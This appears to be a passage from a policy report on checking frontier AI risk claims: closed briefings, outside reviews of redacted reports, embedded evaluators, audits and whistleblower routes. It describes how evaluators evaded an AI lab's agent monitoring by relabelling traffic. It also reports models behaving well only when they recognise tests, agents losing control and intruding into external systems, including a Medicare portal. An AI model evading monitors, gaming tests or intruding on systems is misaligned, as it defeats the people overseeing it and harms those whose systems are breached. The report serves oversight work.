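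Officials can also evade questions in classified briefings. In September 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave senators a legally required briefing on defence strategy, which was not about AI. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Another Republican, Jim Banks, said Colby had answered all his questions, and the public has no transcript to check either account against.

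Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, make a similar complaint about nine closed forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer organised in 2023. The Senate released no comprehensive record of them, and several bipartisan AI bills later failed. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to this because the public never understood the proposals. Their explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that in September 2026 he demanded a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing and cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the briefing took place.

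People who give briefings are usually not under oath, so a committee that needs both secrecy and reliable answers can instead hold a closed hearing and swear in the witnesses.

### What makes a closed briefing useful

Most of the problems above have inexpensive remedies.

| Feature | What a committee should ask for | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in advance | The assessment, including failed runs, several days before | Colby arrived without a statement on the strategy he was supposed to explain |
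| Cleared technical staff | At least one specialist for each party | Rockefeller could not evaluate the surveillance programme |
| A written record | Agreed minutes, stored securely if necessary | Gonzales said congressional leaders had backed the programme in a 2004 meeting; three of them denied it |
| Both parties present | A second session for senior members who miss the first | Thompson and Ramirez missed the Mythos demonstration |
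| Follow-up questions | Written answers by a fixed date | Important questions may go unanswered once the meeting ends |
| A statement of what members may say | A few approved, unclassified sentences | Members say nothing, or repeat claims that nobody can check |

Sending documents in advance would also reduce the presenter's control over a demonstration. If the company sent a list of 30 tests, the committee's specialist could pick two to see on the day. If a live test might take hours, the specialist could instead choose from recordings of every run, including the failures.

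The last row matters because members talk afterwards. In May, Garbarino said that China might be only six to twelve months behind the United States in AI. In July, Representative Michael McCaul put the gap at three to five months. The gap may have narrowed in between, since a Chinese company released a strong new model that month. Neither man gave a source for his estimate. An approved statement after an AI briefing might read as follows (the figures are invented): "The company showed its model finding a flaw in a test program. The model had found the flaw in 6 of 20 earlier runs. We have asked how often the safeguards block such requests, and expect an answer by 1 June." Colleagues who missed the session would know what to ask next, and nothing in the statement would help an attacker.

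Companies brief committees voluntarily, and a company that expects demanding questions may stop coming. Democrats will have more leverage in January, when they can issue subpoenas. At a hearing on 2 December they promised to investigate AI companies, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). One witness, Morgan Plummer of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to require cyber tests before release, incident reports to regulators and access for independent evaluators. If Congress did so, a committee could have the test results before a briefing and spend the time asking about them.

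## How can anyone check a report the public cannot see?

Someone independent has to read the full text of a restricted report and, preferably, examine the records behind it, because nobody can check the report from its public version alone. As of December 2026, outside evaluators do this at Anthropic and have an agreement to do some of it at OpenAI, but only because the companies invited them. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

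The developer or agency usually runs the tests, writes the report and chooses what to restrict, so the recipient has to check for both errors and omissions. Errors are easier to find, since any reader can correct a report that describes 4 successes in 10 runs as a 14% success rate. But if the developer ran 20 more tests and left them out, the report may still look consistent, and the reader would need the test logs or an employee willing to disclose the missing tests to find out.

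### Reading the unredacted report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's unredacted reports began with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR received the five passages redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It also asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR found all five redactions reasonable but had minor complaints. Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and METR thought the company could have published part of one passage with little harm.

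METR was more critical. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought the model might behave well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. It also wanted better evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a staff survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally given more positive answers but changed them after the company followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. The original answers were in Anthropic's public system card, so a careful outsider could have noticed the problem without special access.

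METR learned other facts only through private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that its test of whether the model could secretly complete a side task had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but more inclined to suspect undetected errors in other experiments.

Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and several minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the exchange changed. METR expected Anthropic to publish a text close to the revised version and promised a new review if the differences mattered.

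Anthropic could redact sensitive material from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication. It didn't use the veto, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor point. But readers of a broadly favourable review can't be sure that Anthropic would have let a damning one be published. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

In its later review of the February Risk Report, METR again doubted the staff surveys, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also noticed that Anthropic's overall argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, a kind of gap that a reviewer can find by reading closely.

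Close reading of a report cannot reveal what the company itself doesn't know. METR finished its Opus 4.6 review in March. Five months later, while gathering records METR had requested, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had carried out an intrusion in January. The earlier report could not have included the incident because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

### Working inside the company

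In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, describes two early examples. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March trying to defeat the monitoring of its internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic with a particular label, and changing one software setting replaced that label on an agent's traffic, which then went unmonitored. METR thought this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug within a day of METR finding it.

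For the second assessment, which followed the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because they had so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complaining that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

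After an assessment, the evaluator can publish nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the evidence. A bare statement may do harm if readers mistake it for approval. *Embedded Assessments* recommends a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and make redactions, but not to hide unfavourable findings. The evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

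This rule would still leave room for argument. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor misses 30% of forbidden actions. The rule would clearly let the company redact how the monitor works. But the company might also want to hide the 30% figure because it is embarrassing, and claim that publishing it would encourage attackers. If the evaluator can at least write that the company removed a figure important to the conclusion, a regulator will know to ask for it.

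Some agreements might include an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings and leave only the assessment's purpose and dates public. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but would bias what the public reads. If ten companies hosted assessments, four had serious weaknesses and all four used the clause, the public would see only the six reassuring reports. A legislator should therefore treat a finished assessment without published findings as a reason to call the evaluator. A court or committee may be able to compel disclosure despite the clause.

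Embedded assessment is expensive because few organisations have the necessary expertise and the developer has to vet and supervise the evaluators. Evaluators could also take secrets to a competitor, though company-managed laptops and a waiting period before joining a rival would reduce that risk. Evaluators who stay for years may become friendly with the people they assess, so the paper suggests rotating them or having uninvolved colleagues review their work.

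### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Both commitments are voluntary.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They generally can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it may share details when there is a strong enough reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants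 s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic gave up the veto it had held in March. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish. A legislator who reads an outside review of Anthropic should ask which tier its author was in.

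OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

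Apollo's terms show how much an outside check depends on the details of the agreement. Its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off all weekend, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, and readers could treat that as a warning.

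Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject decides so much of what the investigators see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions it describes are real. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, since an employee studying the same questions could normally talk to colleagues without getting each one approved. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen access.

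Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might achieve little without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. It proposed that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI it will test four, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. An overseer can check such a list for untested claims, but the list is less helpful with dangers the company never made a claim about.

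### The accord, audits and false statements

To explain their new arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI both cite their September pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators, made as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that gave its auditor poor access would face criticism but no penalty. Signatories have wide discretion over access, as the difference between METR's at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI shows. Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.

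Illinois's SB 315, now law, will require each large developer to hire a third party every year from 2028 for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A developer won't be able to skip the audit in a bad year, but the audit covers only compliance. For example, if a developer's framework requires testing every new model for hacking ability, the auditor can find out whether the developer skipped a model, but the developer might still pass after using an easy test that the framework allowed. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

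SB 53 contains no such requirement, but another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state registry where AI auditors would enrol and the public could report their misconduct. It is unclear whether the bill became law. A registry would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not by itself make developers hire an auditor.

The law also punishes some false statements. SB 53 imposes fines for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Federal law goes further and makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly lie to a federal agency or in a congressional committee's investigation about something material, even when the speaker is not under oath. These penalties probably deter invented results better than selective reporting, because prosecutors first have to learn that an omitted test exists.

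California's dispute with OpenAI shows how slowly an investigation can move when a company resists. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and then served a subpoena. He sued on 16 November, the same day OpenAI signed with its four assessors. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI answered with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. Bonta's office says the company admits losing control of its agents at least 80 times but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

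OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. But if the complaint is accurate, invited researchers learned more in six days at OpenAI than the state learned from two months of legal demands.

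### Who can blow the whistle

An employee can reveal an omission that no reviewer thought to look for. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees, who are safety staff, for warning the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation.

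The section of the Act reproduced by CounselStack lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

People who work with classified information need a different route, because they could commit a crime by giving it to a state official or a journalist. An employee or contractor of a US intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates their own agency and can read classified records. Urgent concerns include serious abuses and false statements to Congress about an intelligence activity. The inspector general usually has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The employee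 can also contact the committees directly, but normally has to notify the inspector general and follow security instructions.

Senior officials can block this route. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it by the seven-day deadline, because the Justice Department had advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress learned that the complaint existed when the inspector general wrote to the committees himself. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

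Several people who might discover a problem with an AI risk assessment fall between these routes:

- An engineer outside the safety team notices that a monitor has stopped working. She is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected violation of law, but a broken monitor may not be illegal.
- An outside evaluator finds that a company has left out a failed test. He is not the company's employee, and his contract may forbid him to talk. *Embedded Assessments* recommends agreements that preserve whistleblowing rights and protect evaluators from retaliation.
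- A developer's cleared employee learns that her company's reassuring summary conflicts with the NSA's classified benchmark. She can't give the result to California. The intelligence route is meant for agency staff and contractors, and may not cover someone whose employer merely volunteered a model for testing. The company's summary may not count as an intelligence activity either.

The third case could become more common if more companies join the classified testing scheme. Congress could close the gap by letting anyone with authorised access to a government AI assessment take a concern about it to an inspector general or an intelligence committee.

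### Timing and the Medicare intrusion

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The company discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion.

Part of that delay came after discovery. Even if OpenAI found the intrusion on the last day of August, it took ten days to give notice, twice the five days that the EU's Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. But at least a month had already passed before the company knew of the intrusion. A reporting deadline can't shorten that period, because the clock starts only when the company learns of the incident or has reason to suspect it.

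The other checks would have worked at different speeds. A reviewer who read a complete risk report in July would have found nothing about Medicare. An employee probably had nothing to report until August, and an annual auditor might have arrived months later. Evaluators with continuous access to the agents' logs would have had the best chance of noticing in June, if someone had asked them to look at outside connections. METR and Redwood were at OpenAI for part of the summer, but they were there to investigate Hugging Face.

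### Comparing the checks

The table gives a rough judgement of each check as it stood in December 2026, or as the law will establish it.

| Check | Independence | Access | Cost | Ability to expose an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an unredacted report | Moderate: the company invites the reviewer and may hold a veto | The full text and answers to questions | Low: a small team for a few weeks | Low for missing incidents, good for gaps in the argument |
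| Embedded assessment | Moderate, and better without a veto or exit clause | Systems, staff and records, within agreed limits | High for both sides | High within its scope |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Moderate: compulsory, but the company hires the auditor | Unredacted material relevant to compliance | Moderate, every year | Good for skipped steps, poor for tests nobody promised |
| State investigation | High | What the company hands over or a court orders | High, and slow | Potentially high, but usually after harm |
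| Company whistleblower | High, though one person may be mistaken | Whatever the job involves | Low for the state, possibly severe for the employee | High but unpredictable |
| Inspector general | Moderate: the president can dismiss the inspector | The agency's records, including classified ones | Moderate | High if the inspector looks, but only for government systems |

An embedded evaluator could make the other checks more useful by publishing a list of what it asked for and did not get. *Embedded Assessments* already recommends that developers give evaluators a reason for each refusal. With the list, an auditor or state investigator would know which records to demand first, and a legislator could ask about them without seeing any secret material. An entry might read "logs of outside connections, June 2026, refused for security reasons".
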